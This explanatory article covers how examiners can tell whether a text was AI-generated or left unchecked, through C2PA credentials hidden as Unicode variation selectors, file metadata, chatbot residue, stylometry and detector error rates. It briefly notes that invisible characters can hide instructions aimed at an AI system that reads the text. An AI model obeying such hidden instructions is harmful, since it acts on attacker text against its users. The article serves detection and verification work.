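Recording a later review would require another credential. The standard allows new statements about a file whose content has not changed and lets outside organisations define their own assertions. A journal could therefore have an editor sign a statement after checking an article's references. The statement would be useful evidence of checking if the editor was honest. A missing statement would be evidence that the references went unchecked only if the journal required one for every article.

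### Hiding a credential in plain text

Plain text is only a string of characters, without the room for extra data that a PDF has. C2PA 2.4 offers three ways to attach a credential to text. Encypher, a company that helped write the text part of the standard, has put all three into a free software library. A web page can hold the credential, or a link to it, in its underlying code. Computer programs and some structured documents can hold either one in a comment or header. For text with no such structure, the library turns the credential into invisible characters and puts them after the last word.

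The invisible characters come from Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number so that different computers can display the same text. Unicode includes 256 variation selectors, which normally specify a particular form of the character before them. For example, one selector after a heart symbol specifies a colourful emoji, and another specifies a plain black heart.

A byte of data also has 256 possible values, so each byte of the credential can become one selector. The byte for the letter C, for example, is 67, which becomes the selector U+E0133. The hidden passage starts with an invisible marker and selectors that spell "C2PATXT", and the credential comes later. If the credential is 5,000 bytes long, the text "Hello World" will have more than 5,000 invisible characters after it.

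The credential is stored as invisible characters at the end of the text, so it is normally copied with the whole text but lost if the end is left off. If someone copies everything and then corrects a comma, the signature is still valid but the hash check fails. An examiner could suspect that the text is an edited version of the one the credential describes, but this would be weak evidence, because anyone can paste the same invisible characters after an unrelated text.

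People who maintain Unicode soon objected to the scheme. Constable and Hadley (2026) brought it to the Unicode Technical Committee in January, in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*. They accepted that it was unlikely to interfere with searching or with the display of letters, a common fault of earlier proposals for invisible labels, but objected that it uses valid characters in a way that breaks Unicode's rules for them. They suspected that European law on marking AI output was creating the urgency, and noted that lawmakers might expect even a .txt file to carry metadata.

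The Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026) record a long discussion of fragility, security and conformance. Participants pointed out that text with embedded metadata is structured data rather than plain text. The committee recommended a formal liaison with C2PA and asked for clearer wording on misuse of the selectors.

In March, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) went further, proposing in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* that a selector should count as properly placed only when it directly follows a suitable visible character or space. Software would display any other selector as a missing character, often a small empty box. They proposed this for security, since invisible characters can hide information from readers, including instructions meant for an AI system that processes the text.

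Under that rule, every selector in a C2PA passage would be misplaced, because the first follows an invisible marker and each of the rest follows another selector. A reader could then see thousands of boxes after the last sentence. According to the Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* notes, from mid-2026, the consortium revised its text on variation selectors and conformance, which had not been completely clear. A publisher considering the invisible method would benefit from checking how its readers' software treats these characters.

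For now, many AI texts will have no credential. Anthropic attaches credentials to supported files that Claude generates, and relies on the watermark for text. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, an online tool, lists .png, .jpg and .svg as examples of supported files and doesn't check text. Someone who copies an essay from a Claude chat into Word gets the watermark but no credential. Credentials may become more common on documents, since Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* describes a rollout from August 2026 that includes text and Adobe's Document Cloud products.

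### What ordinary documents contain

An examiner can still read the ordinary metadata of a Word file that has no credential. A .docx file is a ZIP archive, so anyone can change its extension to .zip and read the files inside, which follow an international standard, Office Open XML. PDFs have similar metadata fields, defined by a separate standard.

| Field | What it records | How it can mislead |
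|---|---|---|
| Author | Usually the name in the software's settings when somebody created the file | A reused template can keep an earlier author's name |
| Last modified by | The name in the settings of whoever last saved the file | That person may only have fixed a margin |
| Created and modified | Dates and times, usually from the computer's clock | The clock may be wrong, and an export can start a new file |
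| Total editing time | Minutes of editing, as the program counts them | An idle open document can add minutes, and work in other files doesn't count |
| PDF creator and producer | The program that made the original document, and the one that turned it into a PDF | Millions of unrelated files share the same values |

Some metadata fields identify software rather than a person. Programmers often create Word files with a tool called python-docx, and a chatbot that can run code may do the same. Unless the program changes the defaults, the file's author is listed as "python-docx" and its creation date as December 2013. If a report about events in 2026 has that date, a program almost certainly generated the file. But businesses also use python-docx for invoices and form letters, so these defaults don't establish that an AI wrote the text.

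Word can also store revision identifiers, random numbers that each represent an editing session. The Office Open XML standard defines a session as the editing between one save and the next. Word attaches the current session's number to new paragraphs and stretches of text. An essay typed over three weeks will usually contain many numbers, often several in one paragraph where the writer later changed a phrase. An essay pasted in all at once may have the same number almost throughout.

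Johnson and Davies (2020), in *Using Digital Forensic Techniques to Identify Contract Cheating*, applied this to a real case in which a contract writer had told a university about a student's assignment and the student had admitted paying for it. They built a tool to display the revision identifiers in the file and found a pattern of editing unlike that of an authentic document. But they already knew the student had paid for the work, so the case doesn't show how often honest students produce the same pattern. The assignment was also written by a person, and text pasted from a ghostwriter can look much like text pasted from a chatbot.

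No signature protects these fields. Anyone can open the archive, change the editing time from 2 minutes to 600, and save it. Word's built-in inspector can remove author names and other properties, and many law firms routinely clean their files before sending them.

### A long report with two minutes of editing

Suppose the bridge report is a Word file of 6,000 words that records a total editing time of two minutes. Typing it at 40 words a minute would take two and a half hours, so if the recorded time is right, nobody typed the report into this file.

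If a Word report shows little editing time, the writer may have pasted the text from a chatbot, or from their own draft in Google Docs, a notes program or another Word file. People often paste in their own drafts when an organisation has a template for final versions. A colleague might also have assembled the report from sections that five engineers wrote separately. Saving a document under a new name can restart the editing-time counter, and a file from another program may show zero editing time or not record it.

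Checking is even harder to detect. A careful officer might print the report, compare it with the inspection records over two days, find nothing wrong and never reopen the file, so the counter would stay at two minutes. The counter could also reach nine hours if somebody left the document open overnight, even if nobody was checking it.

An editing time of two minutes is probably still some evidence that nobody checked the text, because a person who checks pasted text in Word will usually keep the file open for longer. The evidence is weaker where innocent causes of a short editing time are common. They are presumably very common in an office that builds every report from a template, and rarer in a class where the teacher told students to write in a single file.

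Metadata is more useful for testing a specific account. If a student claims to have typed an essay into the submitted file over three weeks, a creation time ten minutes before the deadline and two minutes of editing contradict the claim. The same numbers would be expected if the student had drafted the essay elsewhere, so an examiner given that explanation should ask to see the other draft.

### Version history and keystrokes

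Online editors keep a fuller record. Google Docs stores earlier versions with times and the names of the people who made changes, so it can show whether 900 words were added gradually over an evening or all at once. A teacher who receives only a PDF doesn't have this history and would have to ask the student for access to the original document.

Such records were important evidence in *COPA v Wright*, a dispute about the origins of Bitcoin that the High Court in London decided in 2024. The computer scientist Craig Wright claimed to have written the 2008 paper that introduced the currency. He relied on files in LaTeX, a typesetting system, which he kept in the online editor Overleaf. The producer field of the published PDF lists a different program, OpenOffice, and experts for both sides agreed that the author had not used LaTeX. Overleaf's detailed history also showed that Wright had adjusted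 the files in November 2023, shortly before the trial. The judge found that he had forged them.

The history was strong evidence there because Wright had claimed precisely when and how he wrote something. An examiner has much less to compare with the record when the claim is that nobody checked a text.

Writing-process tools record individual actions. Grammarly Authorship, for example, sorts a document's text into what the user typed, what they pasted and what an AI tool produced. Such a log can support an honest student whom a detector has wrongly flagged. It is less reliable against a dishonest student, who can retype a chatbot's answer or use software that types it with pauses and mistakes.

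These logs also cover only what happens inside the document. If an author reads a cited article in another window and finds the citation correct, there may be no keystroke to record. If the author changes a page number, the log would record the change whether the new number was looked up or guessed.

Timestamps can sometimes show that a person had no time to check a text. Suppose a credential records that a chatbot created a 6,000-word court filing at 14:01, and the court's system received it at 14:09. Reading it would take about 25 minutes at a normal pace, so the lawyer almost certainly did not read that file in full before sending it, let alone look up the cases. But the lawyer may have worked on the text in the chat for a week, checked every citation there, and asked for a PDF only at the end. To rule that out, the court would need the chat history, which shows when each passage first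 appeared.

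## What does copying from a chatbot leave in the text?

Many people copy and paste a chatbot's answer into their own document, and the copy sometimes includes things nobody meant to put there. This chatbot residue is an incidental trace, and some of it is visible to anyone who reads the page.

A language model writes plain text, with symbols for bold type and codes for references. The chatbot's app turns these into formatting and clickable links before the user sees the answer. If the conversion fails, or the user copies the unconverted text, the symbols and codes end up in the document. Users can also copy the chatbot's remarks to them, or labels from the screen around the conversation.

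### Citation codes and link tags

Volunteer editors list many traces of copying from chatbots on Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing. Citation codes are among the clearest. When ChatGPT bases a statement on a web page, the model writes a code that points to the page, and the app is supposed to replace the code with a link. Sometimes the code stays in the text as a string containing "contentReference", "oaicite" and a number. Since February 2025, ChatGPT has also left codes such as "turn0search0", according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors*. This code seems to mean the first search result in the first turn of the conversation, counting from zero.

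Hardly anybody would type such a code unless they were writing about chatbots, so it shows that somebody pasted a chatbot's output, but not how much. They may have pasted a single reference into a report that people wrote, or the entire report.

A link tag shows less about whether a chatbot wrote the text. Website owners add labels called UTM parameters to the end of web addresses to track where visitors come from. ChatGPT may add "utm_source=chatgpt.com" to the links it gives as sources, and Microsoft's Copilot may add "utm_source=copilot.com". The chatbot Grok uses "referrer=grok.com". Wikipedia's editors regard the ChatGPT tag as near-definitive evidence that ChatGPT was involved, with rare exceptions where Google has indexed an address that already had the tag. But they warn that some people use a chatbot only to find sources for existing text.

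A historian might write a paragraph, ask ChatGPT for an article on the point, open the link and read the article. The address in the browser will probably still have the tag when the historian copies it into a footnote. Someone who pastes the link without opening it will leave the same tag in the footnote, so the tag is almost no help in telling whether anyone checked the source.

### Symbols, blanks and conversation

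Models format text with a system called Markdown, in which two asterisks on each side of a word make it bold and a number sign at the start of a line makes a heading. Wikipedia has its own markup, so Markdown is out of place there. In October 2026, Markdown was one of the most common signs of new AI text on the site. Elsewhere it can be weak evidence, because programmers type Markdown by hand every day.

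Quotation marks are even weaker evidence of copying. ChatGPT typically uses curly ones, while Claude and Gemini use straight ones, but Word, Macs and iPhones automatically turn straight quotation marks into curly ones. No-break spaces, which look like ordinary spaces but keep two words on the same line, also have many sources besides chatbots, including web pages and word processors.

Text pasted from Gemini into Wikipedia sometimes includes highlighting, apparently from Gemini's "Double-check response" feature, which highlights parts of an answer in the app. The highlighting may therefore mean that the user asked for an automated check, but the European Commission's definition of human review excludes such checks.

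Chatbots also write templates with blanks for users to fill in. In March 2025 somebody complained on Wikipedia about an article on "[Entertainer's Name]" without filling in the name. In December 2025 another person added a reference whose web address was "INSERT_SOURCE_URL_30". Readers cannot open that source, and the person who added it may never have opened one either. People also write templates with blanks, so an examiner should first look for a human-written template with the same wording.

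The most obvious trace is text in which the chatbot addresses its user, such as "Certainly, here is" or "I hope this helps". A draft Wikipedia article from April 2026 contained a passage that began "Delete this section before submission" and continued with advice for the user on answering a reviewer who questioned the sources.

| Residue | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Citation code | Somebody pasted chatbot output | A person may have written the surrounding text |
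| Link tag | The link almost certainly came from a chatbot | A person may have written the text and read the source |
| Phrase addressed to the user | A chatbot probably wrote that passage, and nobody read it closely afterwards | Somebody may have checked the facts before pasting |
| Unfilled blank | Nobody finished that passage | The blank may come from a human template |
| Stray Markdown | Some evidence of pasting, depending on the setting | The writer may use Markdown routinely |
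| Curly quotation marks, no-break spaces | Very little | Ordinary software produces both |
| Dashes, bold lists | Very little | Many people write this way |

Wikipedia's editors now list long dashes, once a popular sign of AI writing, as a historical indicator. They cite a July 2026 study in which Claude was the only current model to use more of them than professional writers, while ChatGPT used fewer. Bold lists are common in manuals, sales material and slides, and some newer chatbots have instructions to use less bold type.

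### Why a stray phrase suggests that nobody read the text

A chatbot's greeting in a finished article is strong evidence that nobody read the text closely, because almost anyone who noticed it would delete it. Most unread texts probably contain no such greeting, though. A watermark, unlike a greeting, can easily remain after a careful reading.

This reasoning depends on the residue being visible. A person can read every word of a report without seeing a tag inside a link, and a code in the middle of a long web address is easy to miss.

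The largest body of examples comes from academic publishing. *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature* (Glynn, 2024) analysed the first 500 entries in Academ-AI, a public collection of papers that appear to contain undeclared AI text. Glynn searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "as an AI language model", added cases from a list kept by the website Retraction Watch, and examined each result by hand. He excluded papers where the context justified the phrase, as it might in an article about chatbots.

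The 500 entries were 449 journal articles and 51 conference papers. Major publishers produced about a fifth of them, and nearly all of those publishers require authors to declare AI use. In 55.2 per cent of the entries, words such as "I" or "my" referred to the chatbot. Nearly half mentioned the limits of the chatbot's training data or its last update, and 31.8 per cent contained "Certainly, here" or a close variant. In 58 papers, the authors had pasted in "Regenerate response", the label of a button in early versions of ChatGPT.

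These percentages can't be used to estimate how common residue is in journals, because Glynn found the papers by searching for residue. About 34 of the papers have publication dates before 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Some of these may be false alarms, but Glynn notes that unscrupulous publishers can falsify dates, and so excluded early papers only where a reputable index confirmed the date.

Journals had retracted or changed 15 of the 500 papers, or 3.0 per cent. They retracted six and formally corrected five, one of which they had first changed without notice. They changed another four without notice. Only one of the five formal corrections brought the paper into line with the publisher's rules on declaring AI. Glynn was already collecting further examples when the analysis came out in November 2024.

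A leftover chatbot phrase can go unread even if the claims around it were checked. In a correction to a medical paper, the authors explained that they had used ChatGPT to edit the English of some newly added content, and had left in "regenerate response" "in their haste". If that is true, they evidently didn't proofread the new passage carefully, but the claims were their own and they may have checked them.

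Leftover chatbot text in a published paper doesn't show that the reviewers were careless. The Scholarly Kitchen (2024), a blog about academic publishing, points out that authors may add such text during revision or even after acceptance. Reviewers of a revised paper may check only the changes they asked for. Many journals also leave typesetting to outside companies and don't reread every page that comes back.

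Leftover chatbot text can still be a good reason to check further. The reference list of a paper in *PLOS ONE* contained the phrase "regenerate response". The journal's editors checked all 76 references, found that 18 did not seem to exist, and retracted the paper. Glynn observes that the invented references might never have been discovered if the authors had copied the chatbot's answer slightly more carefully.

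### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

Citation codes also turned up in a US government report on the causes of chronic disease, which the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) Commission released on 22 May 2025. The Trump administration had commissioned the report, and its 73 pages contained 522 citations. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who led the work, said it relied on "gold-standard" science.

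Reporters at the news outlet NOTUS spent five days going through the citations in the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*. They compared citations with the journals' tables of contents, searched for titles and contacted the supposed authors. Their article, *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*, published on 29 May, identified seven sources that did not appear to exist.

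The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who does study mental health, said she had not written the paper on adolescent anxiety that the MAHA report listed under her name. The lung specialist Harold Farber denied writing a study about overprescribing steroids to children with asthma. A Google search for that study's exact title found only the MAHA report.

The reporters also found dozens of smaller faults, including broken links and wrong issue numbers, and some serious misreadings of real research. The report cited a sleep study of college students as evidence about children. It also cited a review of antidepressants as evidence that therapy alone worked at least as well as medication, but the review had not looked at therapy.

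None of these discoveries depended on finding a trace of AI. *The Washington Post* later reported that several footnotes had "oaicite" in their web addresses. AI researchers told the newspaper that this was a definitive sign that somebody had used AI to compile references, according to Mediaite's *Experts Find ‘Definitive’ Proof AI Used in MAHA Report*. One of these footnotes cited a non-existent asthma study, and another cited a story from Wirecutter, a product review website.

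The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, and a Health Department spokesperson, Emily Hilliard, blamed the problems on formatting. Hilliard told NOTUS that "minor citation and formatting errors have been corrected" and that the substance of the report remained the same. Her statement did not mention AI. The administration deleted the seven non-existent sources and edited the online report several times on 29 May to remove the codes, but the one in the Wirecutter reference stayed until that evening. NOTUS later reported that the updated version contained new errors.

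A formatting mistake could garble a reference to a real paper, but it wouldn't explain the seven missing studies, including a paper attributed to Keyes that she never wrote. The codes make it very likely that ChatGPT supplied at least some of the references. They don't establish who wrote the report's prose, and they can appear in a reference to a real article as easily as in an invented one. On their own, they would have shown only that the writers had used ChatGPT. The evidence that nobody had properly checked the references came from the reporters' search for the studies.

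The unannounced edits also made the evidence harder to find. A reader who first opened the file a week later would have needed an older copy to see it, such as the archived version from 28 May that PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, lists among its sources.

### How Wikipedia uses residue

In August 2025 the English-language Wikipedia adopted a rule called G15, which lets an administrator delete a page with certain signs of AI writing without the seven-day discussion normally required. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* describes it as a rule for text that is obviously machine-generated and unchecked. A page could qualify if it contained a chatbot's reply to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", or if its references were invented or plainly irrelevant.

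G15 accepts only the most objective signs. A high score from an AI detector is not a valid reason for speedy deletion, nor are the subtler habits of style listed on the advice page. The page has no official force of its own. It comes from WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who find and repair AI text, and it stresses that the signs only point to possible problems, such as false claims. It asks editors not to fix only the signs, since cleaning up the formatting could leave a false claim in place and make it harder to find.

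The name of the rule has changed. Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content refers to G15 as "LLM-generated pages without human review", where LLM stands for large language model. By October 2026 the advice page was calling it "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages". The newer name refers only to where the text came from, so applying it doesn't require an inference about what the author failed to do. The change probably reflects a policy from March 2026, when Wikipedia banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, apart from copyediting one's own text and some translation. Because of that ban, editors no longer need to show that nobody reviewed a page.

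The presumptive removal guideline goes further. Once editors have established that a person has a history of using AI, they may undo that person's changes to existing articles without reviewing each one. Wikipedia can use this rule because other editors can restore the text after checking its sources. A university expelling a student or a court fining a lawyer would need stronger evidence about the particular text.

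When residue doesn't settle a case, volunteers still have to read the sources. Ellia Lebleu, one of the cleanup group's founders, says in a news report from Taiwan (林, 2026, *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*) that volunteers now look for stock phrases but also study the editing history and check whether each source supports the claim. In an article about a beetle, they found AI-written passages that cited real but off-topic German and French sources. The French one was about a different organism.

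### Why the codes go out of date

Most of these leftover phrases come from a particular version of a product and stop appearing in new text when the company changes that version. "Regenerate response" could get into a paper only while ChatGPT had a button with that label. Statements about a "last knowledge update" were typical of models from 2022 and 2023 that could not search the web. Refusals with an apology and a reminder that the writer is a language model have also become rare. Wikipedia's editors now list both the refusals and the knowledge-update statements as historical signs.

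New chatbot products leave new traces in copied text. A checklist built from Glynn's 2024 collection would not have included "turn0search0", which appeared the following year. Wikipedia's editors have noticed chatbots adding warnings about how far a source can support a claim, and they date this change to roughly the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026. They consider such warnings much weaker evidence of chatbot use in anything written earlier.

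An examiner therefore needs to know when somebody wrote a text as well as what residue it contains. Residue can also help check a claimed date. If an author says they finished a passage in 2023 but it contains "turn0search0", something is wrong with that account.

Companies have good reason to get rid of residue, since customers see a raw code in a pasted answer as a fault. A chatbot that delivers a finished Word file also removes the copying step at which many of these accidents happen. Glynn notes that authors can remove the obvious phrases with light proofreading, though this may not catch invented information. They can also search a draft for "oaicite" and "utm_source" in less than a minute, without opening any of the sources.

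## Can writing style show that a machine wrote a text?

An author who deletes every leftover code from a draft still keeps the chatbot's vocabulary and sentence structure. Stylometry measures such habits to infer who or what wrote a text. A forensic linguist can use it to compare a disputed text with one person's known writing. A researcher can count words across millions of texts to estimate how many involved AI. A teacher or editor can run a single document through a trained detector, a program that judges from wording alone whether a text is AI-written. Success at one of these uses is not evidence of success at another, though people often confuse them.

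### Comparing a text with one person's writing

A well-known measure for this is Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows introduced in 2002. It relies on very common words such as "the", "of" and "but", because writers need them for any subject and hardly notice how often they use them. The analyst works through four steps:

1. Collect writing by several candidate authors and list the most common words in it, often a hundred or more.
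2. For each word, calculate its average frequency in the collection and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the frequency varies between texts.
3. Convert each frequency into a score: the number of standard deviations above or below the average.
4. For each candidate, take the gap between their score and the disputed text's score on every word, ignoring plus and minus signs, and average the gaps. The result is Delta, and the candidate with the lowest Delta is the closest match.

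Here is an invented example with three words and two candidates.

| Word | Average (standard deviation) | Disputed text | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6.0% (0.5) | 6.5%, score +1.0 | 6.4%, score +0.8 | 5.5%, score −1.0 |
| of | 3.0% (0.4) | 2.6%, score −1.0 | 2.8%, score −0.5 | 3.2%, score +0.5 |
| but | 0.50% (0.10) | 0.40%, score −1.0 | 0.45%, score −0.5 | 0.55%, score +0.5 |

Anna's gaps are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, so her Delta is 0.4. Ben's is about 1.7. Anna is the better match, but the method always finds a closest candidate, even if neither wrote the text.

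An examiner who suspects a chatbot could compare an essay with the student's earlier work. A large difference in wording would mean that the essay is unusual for this student. A chatbot could be the reason, but so could a ghostwriter, a heavy-handed editor, a different kind of assignment or a year of improvement. The comparison also needs a lot of writing known to be the student's, preferably thousands of words of a similar kind.

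AI models can now sometimes identify an author without being given samples of their other writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55 per cent of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Nobody had published those reviews or the reviewers' names, so the model presumably recognised the reviewers' style from their other writing. Well-known authors are easier to identify. Claude Opus 5.5 named nobody correctly for the 91 stories whose authors were unfamiliar to it, and most students would be unfamiliar to it too.

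The same models can often identify which company's AI wrote a text. Fable 5.2 identified the right company for almost every text by an Anthropic, Google or OpenAI model, but for only 35 per cent of texts from eight other developers. It attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Training can pass a style from one model to another, but it would not give the second model the first company's watermark key.

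### Estimating how many texts involved AI

Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve", and those words suddenly became common in scientific papers. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues used such jumps to estimate how many biomedical abstracts had been processed by a language model. They calculated the excess vocabulary, which is the difference between how often each word appeared and how often it was projected to appear based on earlier years.

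If the old trend predicts that 20 of every 100 abstracts will contain a word from a certain list, but 33 do, then something new put those words into at least 13 abstracts. The number written with AI help may be higher, because a model can write an abstract without using any word on the list. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) cites an estimate that at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 had AI help.

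The calculation does not identify the 13 abstracts. An editor with one of the 33 cannot tell from the word alone whether the author would have used it anyway. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) makes the same point about its own estimates, which cover 5.2 million papers and use excess words as one check. Those estimates also cannot separate papers that a model polished from papers that it wrote. In a smaller set of full texts, only 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023 disclosed AI help with the writing, so a missing disclosure is very weak evidence that an author did not use AI.

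Trained detectors can also estimate how much of a large collection was written or edited with AI. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used a free detector called Open Pangram on English-language web pages. It found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10 per cent of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35 per cent. But only about 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date, and Pew warns that they are not a random selection.

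The detector also flagged about 1 per cent of pages collected before ChatGPT existed, and nearly all of those must be false alarms. A researcher can allow for that error in an overall estimate, but that doesn't help the owner of a wrongly flagged page. Pew also ran 62,370 pages through a commercial version, and the two detectors disagreed on 4 per cent of them. That is a lot, given that most pages are human-written and neither detector flags them.

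In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) corrected for both false alarms and missed AI text. They estimated that about 24 per cent of web pages in all languages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They also selected and weighted their pages differently from Pew, so the correction may not explain the whole gap between 10 and 24 per cent.

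A count of one stock phrase is much harder to interpret. Liebergall (2026), in *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it*, reports that the financial newspaper Barron's searched documents from large US companies for the pattern "it's not X, it's Y". It found the pattern in 49 documents from 2023, 100 from 2024 and 208 from 2025. AI probably explains much of the rise. Citizens Financial Group and Synopsys, which both used the pattern, told Barron's that their communications teams work with AI. But the brokerage Schwab said its example was "100% human-generated".

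If companies had kept using the phrase at the 2023 rate, about a quarter of the 208 documents would still have contained it, though chatbots may have written some of the 2023 examples too. People also pick up phrases from what they read. Lawyers and finance staff normally review a shareholder letter before publication, so even if a chatbot wrote the phrase, several people may have checked the letter's figures.

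### How a detector scores one document

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is. They run it through a language model and record the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. Chatbots tend to pick likely words, so their text should surprise the model less than human writing does. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

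perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N).

Four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 have a perplexity of about 2.8, as if the model were choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens each time. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/50, 1/4 and 1/20, the perplexity is about 9.5. Some detectors also measure burstiness, or how much perplexity varies through the text, on the theory that human writing varies more than machine writing. According to the research group Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero relies on both measures.

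But people write predictable prose too. Contracts, laboratory methods and essays by language learners with small vocabularies can all have low perplexity. *Binoculars*, a later free detector, is designed to reduce this problem by comparing the text's perplexity with the perplexity of one language model's predictions as measured by another.

A trained classifier instead learns from examples. Nakajima and Mizuno took abstracts published between 2009 and 2018, so no chatbot can have written them. They had AI models reduce each abstract to its key points and then write it up again. They trained each classifier on 3,164 human abstracts and one AI rewrite of each. Both versions describe the same research, so the classifier has to rely on differences in wording rather than on which topics are popular with AI users. They then set each classifier's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 1 per cent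 of 30,925 other human abstracts.

Commercial developers train their detectors on more varied material. The company Pangram also finds human texts that its detector wrongly flags and trains the detector on them, a method called hard-negative mining.

General-purpose models can now detect AI-written text without special training. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge whether 36,427 documents from 24 public collections were AI-written and to give reasons. The best models did about as well as Pangram's detector. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97 per cent of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones.

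### How often detectors are wrong

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and a free one built on RoBERTa, an older language model. The test used 1,992 human passages from before 2020: novel excerpts, résumés, news articles, blogs, Amazon reviews and restaurant reviews. Average length ranged from 80 words for the Amazon reviews to 967 for the novel excerpts. For each passage, four AI models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) wrote a counterpart of similar content and length. In the table, a text counts as AI if the detector scored it above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

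| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The RoBERTa detector missed few AI passages because it flagged nearly everything. The commercial detectors made more mistakes on short texts. With a separate threshold for each genre, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of the novel excerpts and 2.4 per cent of the Amazon reviews. Pangram wrongly flagged none of the novel excerpts and 0.5 per cent of the Amazon reviews. Jabarian and Imas chose those thresholds using the same passages they tested, so users will probably get slightly worse results.

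The AI models in that test are now old, and the detectors have changed too. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, July 2026) gives the developers' figures for a new version of Pangram. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram, tested the slightly later version 4.1. Two tests independent of the company, one by Epoch AI and one by Nakajima and Mizuno, used the older version 3.3.2. Epoch AI used passages of about 500 words, and the human-written ones came from 99 established authors.

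| Test | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Glickenhaus and colleagues, Pangram 4 | 0.0041% | 0.34% |
| Desai and colleagues, Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | About 3% |
| Epoch AI, Pangram 3.3.2, ordinary requests | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| Epoch AI, Pangram 3.3.2, AI told to imitate an author | Same human texts | 30 of 297 |
| Nakajima and Mizuno, Pangram 3.3.2, scientific abstracts | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the AI model |

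False alarms are rare in every row, so if Pangram flags a few hundred words of ordinary English prose, that is fairly strong evidence that AI produced much of the wording. The smaller tests leave some room for doubt, because even with a true false-alarm rate of 0.6 per cent, a sample of 495 would contain no false alarms about one time in twenty. These results are also only for Pangram. In Epoch AI's test, GPTZero flagged no human passages either, but Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction.

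When a detector doesn't flag a text, that is much weaker evidence, even if nobody has edited the text. In its imitation test, Epoch AI showed a model five passages by an author and asked for something new in the same style, as a student could do with five old essays. Pangram missed 10 per cent of the imitations, GPTZero 11 per cent and Originality.ai 18 per cent. All three missed about a quarter or more of the imitations of scientific writing.

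A detector can correctly identify machine-written text without showing whether anyone checked it. Pangram would be right to flag the wording of Nakajima and Mizuno's rewrites, but scientists had done the research behind them and a leading journal had reviewed it. Desai and colleagues also asked models to judge separately who supplied a text's ideas and who wrote its prose. Fable 5.2 correctly identified who supplied the ideas in 97 per cent of a sample of 860 documents, but a person can supply an idea without checking it.

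### What happens when a new model appears

The wide range of misses in the last row comes from differences between AI models. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite the same abstracts. A classifier trained on a model's own rewrites typically caught more than 99 per cent of them. A classifier trained only on rewrites by the same company's earlier models usually still worked, but it caught only 26.6 per cent of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8 per cent of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. Those two models' vocabularies differed most from their predecessors'. Pangram also missed four in five of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites but did very well on GPT-5's.

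Adding every new model to the detector can cause false alarms or still leave some AI text undetected. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 separate classifiers and flagged an abstract if any of them classified it as AI-written. This caught nearly all the AI text but also flagged about one in eight human abstracts. A single classifier trained on all 23 models kept false alarms below 1 per cent but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

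Detectors trained on newer models can also miss text from older ones. Classifiers trained on OpenAI's three latest models caught at most 0.2 per cent of GPT-4's rewrites. A journal examining papers from 2023 therefore needs a detector that still covers that year's models, and the newest version may not.

### False accusations

Much of the distrust of detectors stems from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes the study, reports that seven popular detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers but were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders. False alarms fell sharply when the researchers had ChatGPT make the vocabulary of the non-native essays sound more native, and rose when they had it simplify the vocabulary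 of the American essays. The detectors were reacting to plain word choice, so a student who had written an essay without AI could have avoided suspicion by having AI revise it.

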